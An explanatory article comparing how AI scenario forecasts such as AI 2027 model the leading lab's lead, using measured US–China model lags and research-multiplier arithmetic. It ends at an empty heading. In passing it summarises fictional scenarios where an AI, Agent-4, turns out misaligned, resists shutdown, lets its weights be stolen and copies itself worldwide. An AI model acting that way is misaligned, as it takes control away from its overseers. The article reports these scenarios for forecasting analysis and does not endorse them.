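# How AI scenario forecasts model the leading project's lead over its rivals

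## The scenarios and what they mean by a lead

A scenario forecast is a story about the future told in dated steps, meant either as a serious guess or as an aid to planning. Since 2024 several writers have published such stories about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best people at nearly all mental work. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025).

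Most of these scenarios put one AI project ahead of its rivals, and much of the plot depends on how far ahead it is. A project with a year's lead can stop to examine an AI that seems dangerous, while one with a month's lead probably cannot, or its staff will believe that they cannot. The scenarios differ in the size of the lead, in what makes it grow or vanish, and, less visibly, in what they measure as a lead.

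### Basic terms

The AIs in these scenarios are large neural networks. Developers train a network by adjusting a vast set of numbers, the *model weights*, until the network performs well. In *AI 2027*, the weights fill a file of several terabytes on a guarded server. Anyone who copies the file and has enough hardware can run the AI. *Algorithmic secrets* are the unpublished methods used in training. Many are short enough to pass on in conversation, so a company can lose them when a researcher changes jobs.

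Training and running AIs both take huge numbers of specialised chips. A project's or country's *compute share* is the fraction of the world's AI-relevant computing power that it can use. A project's share can be much smaller than its country's. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China holds about 12% of the world's total in mid-2026, but the group around its leading company, DeepCent, has a little under half of that, or just under 6% of the world's total.

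The *research multiplier* is how many times faster a project makes algorithmic progress with its AIs than it would without them. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research with AI yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. Kokotajlo and colleagues' figure covers the whole research process, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish, but excludes gains from bigger computers. They attribute about half of current AI progress to better algorithms, so if the multiplier is 2 and hardware grows as before, overall progress is 1.5 times as fast (0.5 × 2 + 0.5).

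Progress can still run into limits when the multiplier is high. In the authors' example, the cost of training a model of a given quality has been halving every year, and when the multiplier jumps to 100, it starts halving every 3.65 days. If ordinary research would have reached its limits after five to ten years, accelerated research reaches them after 18 to 37 days.

An AI is *misaligned* if its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. Developers may not notice the difference, because they shape behaviour through training and cannot reliably read the resulting goals from the weights. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company trains its model on a set of written rules, but its staff can say only that the model seems to follow them so far. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A *decisive advantage* is a lead large enough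 for its holder to impose its will on all rivals.

### The texts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. The series, which is more an argument with a timeline than a story, claims that AI able to do an AI researcher's job could plausibly arrive by 2027 and would then speed up its own development, and that the American government would end up running the effort. It aims to persuade American readers that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the democracies must reach it first, with time to spare. In its scenario, China mobilises late, builds power plants and chips on an enormous scale, and steals the algorithms it lacks from badly guarded American companies. The democracies have more room to slow down at the dangerous moment if they have kept a larger lead.

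*AI 2027* followed on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo also came from OpenAI, and his co-authors include Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable. They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, and offered prizes for rival scenarios. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of its AI to build the next. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, falls behind, and China steals OpenBrain's weights. Later in 2027, OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their newest AI, Agent-4, is misaligned, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues anyway and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to a model it can monitor, and a small committee ends up in charge of the superintelligence that follows.

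OpenBrain has no close American rival in that story. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), the "four-way race scenario" for short, gives it two. Steven Veld was a fellow of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and worked with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the scenario, published in early 2026, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs trail OpenBrain by a month, and DeepCent is further back. Veld also has Agent-4 resist its shutdown. It lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and later spreads copies of itself around the world. The story ends with a bargain between AIs and governments.

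The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote *The future of AI* for policymakers who want to test a policy against several futures. It contains five scenarios with two endings each and draws on material available up to April 2025. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research quickly automates itself or stalls, and in whether one developer dominates or many compete. In "Plateau", progress stalls for lack of good training data, and AI settles into useful, narrow products. In "Big AI", a few American firms come to control the AI agents that daily life depends on. Other scenarios cover rivalry between states and a rapid takeoff.

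### What kind of evidence a scenario is

Kokotajlo and colleagues drafted the first few months of their story, asked what would come next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people play the companies and governments through an imagined crisis) and on comments from more than 100 readers. This is a good way to catch steps that do not follow from one another, but it does little to establish that the starting numbers are right, and how players act in a game is only weak evidence of how a president would act. Kokotajlo nonetheless draws on the games when judging other scenarios. In a comment on the AI Futures Project page, he wrote that the upheaval and quick treaty in Veld's story felt a bit too fast and too optimistic, but that such things happen often enough in the exercises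 for him to take the possibility seriously.

*AI 2027* depicts one of many possible futures, as its authors stress, and a story with dozens of specific events is unlikely to come true in full. Readers can learn more from the links between events, such as the claim that a theft of weights shortens a rival's delay by a certain number of months. These links are firmer up to the end of 2026, where the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI-driven research changes the trends themselves, and the authors thought events might run up to about five times faster or slower than they wrote. Nearly everything that changes the lead in the story happens in this later, less certain period.

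The year in the title, 2027, was the authors' modal year for the arrival of superhuman AI when they published, meaning the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. The mode and median can differ this way when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still have a median after 2030.

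Of the four texts, Veld's is the closest to a controlled experiment because it changes two assumptions and keeps the same calendar. The control is far from perfect, because Veld also made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important. He told readers that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. He also followed the branch in which the final bargain holds, largely because that branch was easier to model. So the different outcome cannot be attributed to the narrower lead alone.

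CFG's staff instead reduced 25 drivers of AI development to nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. They discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest. They call the result "not predictive". Two of the nine questions are whether the top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one, and whether any developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The answers are yes and no at the start of both *AI 2027* and the four-way race scenario, although *AI 2027* has a dominant company and the four-way race has three that are nearly level. Questions this coarse are of little help in judging what difference a few months more or less of a lead would make.

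Some texts in the genre recommend a course of events rather than predict one. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) proposes that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Dozens of companies are free to catch up with the frontier under this plan, which intentionally eliminates the leading project's lead.

### The authors' dates after November 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates first later, then earlier. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), updated that December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the modellers now expected AI to help less along the way. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they raised to about 75% in July.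 In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their timelines only slightly.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November, they wrote that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated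 that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the story. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. The 1.7 is for overall progress. If all of the acceleration came through algorithms, and algorithms still made up half of progress, the research multiplier would have to be about 2.4.

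Such a large shift in one season raises the question of how far to trust the forecast. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticized the group's model because a single uncertain parameter could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The parameter governs whether AIs' "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can complete, grows faster than exponentially. The group acknowledged the problem in August and turned to direct estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. For November it also ran several simple extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These results are somewhat reassuring, though much of the data comes from one company.

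*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects on different grounds. Karthik Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, and he still thinks they bear on the automation of AI research. But he argues that an AI that is superb at AI research may need data from other fields before it can beat experts there, and METR did not measure that step. He also suspects that Anthropic's extra computing power for experiments explains part of the speed-up. The first objection weakens only the forecast for superintelligence, while the second, if correct, also weakens the forecast for automated research.

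Veld expects many of the same dynamics if the story takes place in 2030 or 2035, because its course depends more on the speed of takeoff than on when takeoff starts. This seems right for the mechanics of a lead but is less convincing for the starting positions, since shares of the world's chips and the security of AI companies will have changed by then.

### Four things called a lead

One project's "lead" over another may mean the number of months the rival is behind, the gap in capability, the difference in compute share, or the gap between their unreleased models. A project can be ahead on one of these measures and behind on another.

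Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, run their AIs on the same test. In January Alder's best AI scores 100 and Birch's scores 70, and Birch will reach 100 in April. Both companies release their models immediately, and each has 20% of the world's computing power. Then AI starts to speed up research at both. By July Alder's best AI scores 250 and Birch's scores 160, and Birch will reach 250 in October. But Alder has stopped releasing its best work, and its customers still use a model from March that scores 140. Birch still sells its best AI. Birch has also opened new data centres, and Alder's share of computing power has fallen.

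| Who leads, and by how much | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Months of lag, best unreleased models | Alder by 3 months | Alder by 3 months |
| Capability gap, best unreleased models | Alder by 30 points | Alder by 90 points |
| Capability gap, released models | Alder by 30 points | Birch by 20 points |
| Compute share | Level, 20% each | Birch, 30% to 15% |

In July, people who measure the lead differently can disagree about Birch's position without any of them being wrong. A journalist who compares products ranks Birch first. An investor who counts chips also ranks it first, and may expect it to catch up soon. An engineer who could see inside both companies would put Birch three months behind, the same as in January, while a general who wants to know what each AI can do today would find the gap three times as wide.

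"Lead" on its own is best used to mean the time a rival needs to reach the leading project's current capability. A project uses up this time when it pauses. Kokotajlo and colleagues use the same measure when they place OpenBrain's competitors some months behind. Aschenbrenner also speaks in months and years, but he expresses an advantage in algorithms as the larger cluster of chips a rival would need to match it too. His argument that a lead of only months might be decisive is about the capability gap, because a few months during a fast takeoff could separate a roughly human-level AI from a vastly superhuman one.

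Veld deliberately separated two of the measures. In the diagrams in the LessWrong version of the scenario, the size of a company's box shows how much computing power it owns, and the size of an AI's box shows how much that AI could accelerate AI research relative to 2025. Elaris has a compute advantage but still falls behind OpenBrain, because it makes its AI reason in readable text, which is safer but less efficient. Gaps between unreleased models are the hardest for outsiders to learn about. In Veld's story, the Chinese government knows what OpenBrain's unreleased Agent-2 can do only because it has spies inside the company.

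## How far behind the rivals start

Two of the three main scenarios specify how many months behind the rivals start. Government institutes and independent analysts have since measured gaps of a few weeks to more than a year between real AI companies.

### What the scenarios assume

*AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's competitors 3–9 months behind it in late 2025 but does not place each competitor within that range. The lead is hardly visible in the products on sale, because OpenBrain sells Agent-0 while its researchers are already developing a better model, Agent-1. By early 2026 several rival products match or beat Agent-0, including one whose weights anyone can download, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. OpenBrain also has a lot of hardware, with data centres that need 6 of the 38 gigawatts that AI uses worldwide in 2026, or about 16%.

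DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models in mid-2026, mainly because it lacks chips. China has 12% of the world's computing power, from a mix of smuggled Taiwanese chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best. The older technology is harder to work with, and supply is a constant problem. The Chinese government also does little to help until mid-2026, when the country's leader starts to nationalise AI research, has the companies share what they know and directs more than 80% of new chips to a single site. The six-month gap therefore reflects China's position just before it puts its whole effort into one project.

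In the AI Futures Project's four-way race scenario, Veld kept DeepCent over six months behind but moved the American rivals much closer, because at the start of 2026 a few companies were competing for first place and none dominated. In the story, each of the three American companies has a speciality in early 2027. Elaris sells a very reliable personal assistant, NeuroMorph leads on nearly every coding test, and OpenBrain has the best automated researcher. OpenBrain's one-month lead is in AI research, where Agent-2 helps its staff even before the model finishes training, so a customer comparing the three companies' products might not notice the lead.

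Aschenbrenner gave no starting lag in months. In mid-2024 he considered the best Chinese models about as good as those of second-tier American companies, and thought many were little more than copies of American open releases. He focused on how China could catch up. It could already make chips with a 7-nanometre process, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and Huawei's chip gave perhaps a third to a half of Nvidia's performance per dollar. He thought this was good enough, though he admitted nobody knew how many such chips China could make. He expected electric power to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and in a decade China had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total.

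He thought the West's lead in algorithms could, in a few years, be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, unless spies stole it. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 and was competing seriously a year and a half later.

### How analysts measure a lag

Most published measurements start from *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. The strongest Chinese models of 2026, from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, are open-weight, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed. The simplest method is to take an open-weight model, find the first closed model that did at least as well on the same tests, and count the days between the two releases.

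In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot released Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, and measuring to that date gives a lag of 52 days.

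So one model on one index can be 52, 64 or 93 days behind, depending on the dates. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when the follower's next model arrives, so it is smallest when measured on launch day. The research firm SemiAnalysis instead measured how long a leading model stayed unmatched. On its tests, no open model caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo until Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, more than a year after GPT-3.5 Turbo came out. Raschka puts the same Llama model just 71 days behind the best models of the time. The two results are compatible because a company that rarely releases models can skip a generation when it does, and Llama scored well above GPT-3.5 Turbo (86 points to 76).

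Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made a similar comparison for hacking ability. Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which put it six to seven months behind. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 about a month earlier, so the lag at release was closer to five or six months.

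The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), used a method from school testing, item response theory, to judge DeepSeek V4 Pro. It treats the AIs as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each AI *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the AI solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI's staff estimated an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each task, defined so that a model succeeds half the time when the two are equal. They fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They then drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. The Chinese line was about eight months behind.

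The same calculation also gives the capability gap. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore more than twelve times as high, so if DeepSeek V4 solves a certain task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI repeated the exercise in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked hacking ability separately, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July) and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026).

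| Chinese model (2026) | Tests | Comparable American models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | Chosen by DeepSeek | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | CAISI, general | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI, general | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, cyber | Various | 4–7 months |
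| Kimi K3, July | Raschka, general | Not named | 95 days |
| GLM-5.3, September | Barry, cyber | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months in October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | Raschka, general | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | AISI, cyber | Claude Mythos 5 | 4–5 months |

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. That average is about as large as the higher figures in this section.

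Some signs suggest the gap has narrowed. AISI's estimate of the cyber gap was 6–10 months through most of 2025, fell to 4–7 months by July 2026 and has "broadly held" since. On Raschka's index, Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days in July to 64 in November. However, a one-month difference between two releases is weak evidence of a trend, because release timing alone can change the lag by that much.

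### Why the figures differ

The estimated gap depends most on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, its V4 model was about two months behind. CAISI's staff found a gap of eight months using tests they had committed to in advance, including two with questions that developers had not been able to train on. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a non-public test in which the AI rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60%, and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

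The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* reports the same pattern for open models in general. Across 17 sets of tests, it found a lag of 8–10 months on the private sets and 4–6 months on the public ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to tests they know it will face. Older tests may also be too easy to separate the best models. On three sets of high-school contest problems, GLM-5.2 and most of the American models in CAISI's comparison scored between 95% and 99%, so those tests are almost useless for measuring a gap.

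Impressions of America's lead can differ widely, as they did over Kimi K3 in July. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that the model had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking and that America's lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought the model had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months.

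The blogger scaling01 noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 launched seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Claude Fable 5, but doubted that the benchmark results meant China had caught up. The time between launches measures the lag only if the later model is as good as the earlier one. Kimi K3 trailed both American models on Artificial Analysis's main index. On the index Raschka used, it reached a level that a closed model first reached in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test by the British and American institutes, rated it "significantly below" the most recent frontier models at hacking.

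The scenarios depend on how well each AI can do AI research, which few of these tests measure directly. The evidence closest to AI research suggests a larger gap than the general indices do. PortBench at least tests demanding software work, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 each scored a little over half of GPT-5.5's result. Researchers at Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing an experiment or writing a short research report. According to Mantell and Stewart, no model reliably met their standards, but the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

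Developers may deliberately limit their models' hacking ability, which would lower their scores on cyber tests. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported. The lag of four to five months implied by AISI's results may therefore overstate how far behind Moonshot is in general.

Public tests can also miss a company's best model. Raschka compares only publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders of important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that comparable models had arrived, including GLM-5.3. They work for Anthropic,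 which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's scores roughly agree with their claim (160 for GLM-5.3 and 165 for Mythos Preview).

Outsiders at least knew that Mythos Preview existed, which isn't true of unannounced models. If American companies use their best models internally for two months longer than Chinese companies do, a public lag of six months means a true lag of eight. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so the true lag could be less than eight months, or even less than six.

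Finally, a country's best open-weight model is a poor measure of how far behind the country is. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. By that measure, the United States would be about three months behind China. The measure works better for China because its strongest known models are open, but a Chinese company could stop publishing its weights at any time, and the measured lag would then grow without any change in what the company can do.

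Some of the disagreement between averages also comes from mixing categories. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months for open models in October 2025, when the comparison could still include American models such as Llama. Epoch AI found a lag of four months for the period since January 2026. Both are well below the seven-month average for Chinese models since 2023. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, a newsletter article, puts open models 6–18 months behind throughout their history. That range is an experienced observer's overall judgement and can't be checked as Raschka's dates can.

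### How close the leading American companies are

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, is the most useful common scale for comparing the American companies. On 23 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Google's three-point gap corresponds to roughly two and a half months.

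The order changed within weeks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had scored 174. That is five points above GPT-6 Astra, or about four months of progress at the usual rate. But this compares a company that has just released a model with rivals whose next models are still in development, and Google had shown how quickly such a gap can close. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, and Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, scored 166. Google's real progress in those weeks was less than nine points, because Flash models are its smaller, cheaper line.

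Converting points into months is also imprecise. In 2026, open models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points. At 14 points a year, that would be almost seven months, but the gap measured by release dates was four. This is probably because the frontier moves in jumps, so an open model that matches the frontier from just before a recent large jump can be many points behind but only a few months behind.

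A one-month lead like OpenBrain's in the four-way race would be worth little more than one point on Epoch AI's index, which is too little to detect. The uncertainty range for OpenAI's o3, for example, spans about three points, from 145.3 to 148.5. In November Epoch AI's statisticians gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, although the two models had the same rounded score. Different tests disagree by more than a point. In the October week when the two models tied on Epoch AI's index, Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 53, and Willison listed Kimi K3.1 Pro between them at 55.

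### Which assumptions have held up

*AI 2027*'s forecast that DeepCent would be six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 was a good one. CAISI found that the best Chinese model of April was eight months behind and the best of June was six months behind. Only Kimi K3, in July, had a shorter lag, of about three months, and that was on a more favourable set of tests. The comparison slightly favours *AI 2027* because its forecast counted OpenBrain's unreleased models, so the real distance to the best American models may well have been more than six months. In the four-way race, DeepCent is still more than six months behind in early 2027, which looks a little high if the general indices are right and about right if the cyber and software tests are a better guide.

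China's share of computing power is also close to the forecast. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the computing power installed worldwide since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. *AI 2027* puts China's share at 12%. The difference of two percentage points means little, because a count of where chips arrive may miss smuggled ones and does not show who rents the machines.

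Chinese companies trail by only months despite a hardware disadvantage of about seven to one. They may be making better use of their chips, or benefiting from published research, stolen secrets or the outputs of American models. They also have little revenue. Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025, while the fictional OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026.

China's AI industry is less centralized in reality than in *AI 2027*, where the companies begin to pool their research under DeepCent's leadership in mid-2026. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot took turns producing the best Chinese model that year, and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January and later announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai. Each of them has presumably worked with much less than the nearly 6% of world computing power that DeepCent's group has in the story. If so, they matched the forecast lag without merging, and the Chinese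 government might narrow it further by combining them. This is far from certain, because combining companies takes time and can go badly.

*AI 2027* was less accurate about OpenBrain's American competitors. Its range of 3–9 months fits Google at some points in 2026, and many smaller companies, but not the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, which were level in October. Veld's description of several nearly equal companies was still accurate that autumn. His exact figure of one month remains untested because it refers to research ability inside the companies. The public scores are consistent with a lead of one to three months.

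Aschenbrenner's forecasts need more interpretation because he attached few numbers to them. He was right that American companies would stay ahead and that it was a mistake to count China out. He described Chinese models as second-tier at best, which was fair enough in 2024 but no longer applied in October 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above the best models of OpenAI and Google on Artificial Analysis's main index. He contrasted a healthy lead of two years with a lead of two months, and the measured lead is much nearer to two months.

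His account of how China would get there, by outbuilding the United States and stealing algorithms, has fared worse so far. China has a tenth of the world's computing power, so it has clearly not outbuilt the United States. The Chinese companies have come closer despite their hardware, but test scores cannot show whether they did so by stealing algorithms, because a stolen method raises a score as much as one discovered independently.

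The part about chips could still come true, because shares of computing power can change fast. Capacity added per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grows at the same rate, about 60% of it is always less than a year old. China could then raise its share from 10% to 25% in one year by obtaining about 35% of the new capacity, three and a half times its present portion. That would take a far larger supply of chips than China has had so far. But Aschenbrenner was writing about what China could do in a few years once its government made AI a priority, and he wrote only two and a half years ago.

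## How automated research widens or preserves a lead

In the three main scenarios, AIs eventually do most of the research on their own successors. From then on, the number of months between two projects is a poor measure of the gap in their progress. A company two months ahead may have made years' worth of progress that its rival hasn't, even though the rival may need only two months to reach the same point.

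### Converting months into progress

The research multiplier makes it possible to turn a lag into a capability gap, at least roughly. At a multiplier of 10, each month of lag is worth ten months of progress at human pace, meaning without AI. The distance between the leader and a rival is therefore the leader's multiplier added up over the months of lag:

G(t) = ∫ m(s) ds, from s = t − L to s = t.

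Here m is the leader's multiplier, L is the lag in months, and G is the gap in months of progress at human pace. The gap equals the lag times the leader's average multiplier during the lag.

In *AI 2027*, AI multiplies OpenBrain's research speed by 10 in June 2027 and by 25 in August, when DeepCent is two months behind. If the multiplier rises steadily, it averages 17.5 over those two months, and the gap equals 2 × 17.5 = 35 months of work by unaided researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume exponential growth between milestones in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, which would make the gap 33 months.

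In early 2026, by contrast, OpenBrain's multiplier is only 1.5, so DeepCent's six-month lag in the middle of the year equals nine months of progress. DeepCent later shortens its lag by stealing Agent-2. By August 2027 it is only two months behind, but the gap measured in progress is almost four times as large.

The gap then grows much faster. OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 50 in September. In the race ending, OpenBrain has what Kokotajlo and Lifland call a superintelligent AI researcher by November, and they give such an AI a multiplier of 250. Filling in October by exponential growth gives these gaps:

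| 2027, race ending | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's lag | Gap at human pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 25 | 2 months | About 3 years |
| October | About 110 | 2 months | About 9 years |
| November | 250 | 3 months | About 24 years |

If DeepCent had still been two months behind in November, the gap would have been about 21 years. The extra month of lag adds only three years, and the rising multiplier accounts for the rest of the growth since August.

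Discoveries get harder to make, though, so a year of progress at human pace doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate is that people working without AI help on fixed hardware would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human researcher to a superintelligent AI researcher. They define a superintelligent researcher as one that exceeds the best human researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median researcher at a leading company. They estimate that the next step, to an AI that far outperforms people at everything, would take people another 95 years. The 24-year gap in November is therefore slightly larger than the first step, and DeepCent has roughly the AI that OpenBrain had in August.

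### Why the lag can stay the same

In August, DeepCent's AIs give it a multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain had in June. That is only 40% of OpenBrain's current multiplier of 25, but the gap in months isn't necessarily growing. If DeepCent goes through each stage as fast as OpenBrain did, it will reach 25 in October, still two months behind.

More generally, the lag changes at the rate

dL/dt = 1 − (rival's speed now) / (leader's speed when it was at the rival's present level).

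If the rival goes through a stage at the same speed as the leader did, the lag stays constant, however much faster the leader has become since. If the rival goes at 80% of the leader's earlier speed, the lag grows by 0.2 months per month. If the rival is faster than the leader was, it catches up. This could easily happen, since a follower can skip experiments it knows failed and go straight to methods it knows work.

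In the story, OpenBrain's American competitors lag by a roughly constant number of months. They are 3–9 months behind in late 2025. In July 2027 they release AIs that approach what OpenBrain had in January, so judging by their products, they are still about six months behind. But OpenBrain's multiplier has risen from 3 to more than 10 in the meantime, so those six months now amount to over three years of progress at the human pace. The companies recognise that they can no longer compete and lobby for regulations to slow OpenBrain down.

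DeepCent should be progressing more slowly in August than OpenBrain was in June, even though both multipliers are ten, because it has fewer chips. Its lag should therefore be growing. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and Lifland define every company's multiplier as if the company had OpenBrain's staff and chips, so DeepCent's figure describes how useful its AIs would be to OpenBrain.

The scenario's numbers allow a rough estimate of how fast. In August, DeepCent has 10% of the world's computing power and OpenBrain has 20%. OpenBrain was at DeepCent's August stage in June, so the estimate compares DeepCent's hardware in August with OpenBrain's in June. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another of the supplements, gives the leading company the equivalent of 9 million Nvidia H100 chips on average in the second quarter of 2027. The same projection implies a world total of around 70 million in August,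 which gives DeepCent about 7 million, a little under four-fifths of what OpenBrain had.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a company with a tenth of its present computing power would do research at 40% of its present pace. By the same relationship, DeepCent's shortfall in computing power would slow its research by about a tenth. If research speed were proportional to computing power, the shortfall would slow it by just over a fifth. Across these two cases, DeepCent's lag would grow from 2 months in August to between 2.3 and 2.7 months in November.

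In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in August, September and October, and three months behind in November if OpenBrain keeps racing. These figures are surely rounded, so an increase from 2.4 to 2.6 months would be enough to produce the change. If the lag had grown by a full month in one month, DeepCent would have made no progress. The hardware-based estimate covers the smaller increase, but only in its upper half. DeepCent also loses its last spy in August and then has to train its own models, which could explain some of the slowdown.

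Kokotajlo and colleagues write that DeepCent is going at half OpenBrain's pace "mainly due to the compute deficit", but by their own multipliers, most of the difference comes from DeepCent being two months behind on the same curve. A policy that took away more of DeepCent's chips would lengthen its lag, but giving it as many chips as OpenBrain would not immediately bring it up to OpenBrain's speed.

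### Where the multipliers come from

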